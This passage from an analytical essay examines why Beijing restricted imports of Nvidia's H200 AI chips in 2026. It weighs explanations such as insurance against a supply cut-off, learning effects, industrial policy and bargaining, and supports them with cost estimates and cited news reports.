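Beijing mostly chose independence. In January 2026 customs officers were told to block Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. When Beijing relented in July, it was considering allowing fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that this was less than half of what companies had requested. The BGR figures imply a price of about $27,000 per H200, well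 below Huawei's September quote for the much slower 950DT.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does it account for the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of national power | China buys every useful chip, foreign or domestic | Only if independence is itself part of power |
| Insurance against a cut-off | China builds up domestic suppliers and stockpiles foreign chips | Partly |
| Learning that lowers future costs | China guarantees orders for domestic chips until they improve | Yes, if refusing foreign chips leads to more domestic production or better software |
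| Long-standing industrial policy | China favours domestic suppliers in many industries | Yes |
| Protection of Huawei | China favours Huawei over other Chinese chipmakers | Yes, but the rules help Huawei's Chinese rivals too |
| Lack of alternatives | Companies take whatever chips they can get | No |
| Bargaining with Washington | China lifts its limits in return for concessions | Possibly |

Most companies buy Ascends because they lack alternatives, but that doesn't explain why the state turned away a better chip, the H200. Companies wanted the H200 enough that some considered paying extra for it on the black market after the January block, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

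Beijing's refusal to let most companies buy Nvidia's H200s is strong evidence that it did not put winning a near-term race above everything else. A government that wanted as much AI capability as possible would have let companies buy both H200s and Ascends. Huawei could sell everything it made, so imports would have displaced few of its sales in 2026. Nvidia's inventory of 700,000 H200s would have added computing power equal to about 80% of Huawei's output for the year. The exceptions Beijing made show that it still cared about the race. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* notes that Beijing gave permission to a few important companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend.

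#### Insurance

Insurance can justify a high cost without any wish to win. Suppose that losing all foreign chips would cost Chinese companies $100 billion, and that a well-developed domestic industry would halve the loss. (Both figures are invented.) The industry would then save $50 billion in a cut-off, and paying P for it in advance makes sense if

probability of a cut-off × $50 billion > P

Buying enough 950DTs to match the arithmetic throughput of the 180,000 H200s kept out of ByteDance's and Tencent's mainland data centres would cost about $7.9 billion more than buying the H200s. As insurance, that extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 16%. Matching Nvidia's whole inventory of 700,000 H200s would cost about $31 billion extra, which is worthwhile if the chance is above about 61%.

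A Chinese official could reasonably have assumed even the higher probability over several years. Every year from 2022 to 2026, Washington restricted something that China was buying or renting. Then, on 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The sales were still legal, so a buyer that relied on American approval would have lost its supply anyway.

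But insurance against a cut-off doesn't fully explain the refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips. A buyer who might soon lose a supply would normally stockpile, as Huawei did with foreign memory in 2024, and H200s already in Chinese data centres would keep running after a cut-off. Refusing them makes sense as insurance only if having more Nvidia chips would delay the development of domestic ones, for example because programmers would keep writing for CUDA. Cybersecurity concerns, which The Straits Times mentions, are another possible reason, since a government that suspected a foreign chip of hidden weaknesses would not want to stockpile it.

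#### Learning

Learning could also justify spending more today. *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* finds that when effort also changes the size of the reward, a contestant can sometimes gain by committing to higher costs, for instance by choosing an inefficient technology. A country that gains experience with every chip it makes might be in that position.

China could plausibly recover the $7.9 billion through cheaper production. At September prices, all the Ascends in Epoch AI's model for 2026 would cost about $28 billion. If experience made the same quantity 10% cheaper to produce, China would save $2.8 billion a year and break even in just under three years.

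Refusing H200s could not raise Huawei's output in 2026, because supply limited it. Any manufacturing gain would have to come later, from factories investing more because they expect a protected market. That gain would also be limited. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, and until then experience can improve SMIC's yields much more than its transistor density. The case that refusing the chips helps China learn is stronger for software, since developers without enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascends work.

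#### Industrial policy and protection

Industrial policy is a simpler explanation for the spending. China's national chip fund dates from 2014, and the 2017 AI plan already aimed at global leadership by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) compares the computing network to earlier campaigns that built national champions such as Huawei. Beijing also banned Micron's memory in 2023, before it turned against Nvidia's chips.

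Protecting domestic suppliers makes sense only once they have something to sell, which would explain why an old policy led to a refusal only in 2025, after Nvidia had dominated the Chinese market for years. Huawei reached volume production of the 910C that year, and several smaller chipmakers were growing quickly by then.

China's support extends beyond Huawei, so protecting that one company does not fully explain it. The chips that passed the government's security review in May 2026 also came from Alibaba, Shanghai Biren and Moore Threads, and a ban on foreign chips helps all of them. David Sacks, the White House official then responsible for AI policy, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting Nvidia's H200 in favour of domestic chips. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, which carries his remarks, also reports that Beijing was backing its chipmakers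 with incentives of up to $70 billion.

Bargaining is harder to rule out as a motive. According to TradingPedia (2026), people familiar with the January restrictions did not know whether Beijing wanted to block the H200, support domestic chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington. But bargaining would not explain why Beijing, after relenting, told ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

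Industrial policy, supported by a reasonable fear of losing foreign supply, best explains why China refuses foreign chips, helps several domestic chipmakers and makes exceptions for companies that train the most advanced models. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if China had reliable access to foreign chips. It would then relax its limits on them if it only wanted insurance, but keep the limits until its own companies could compete if it wanted to build an industry. Nvidia's withdrawal makes such access unlikely in the near future.

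The refusal also sets only a modest lower bound on how much Beijing values independence. Beijing accepted a loss to Chinese companies of probably between $2.6 billion and $31 billion. The lower figure is the extra cost of matching the memory bandwidth of ByteDance's and Tencent's excluded chips, and the higher is the extra cost of matching the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's whole inventory. Even the higher figure is about a quarter of what major Chinese technology companies expected to invest in 2026. Companies that could install the chips abroad lost less.
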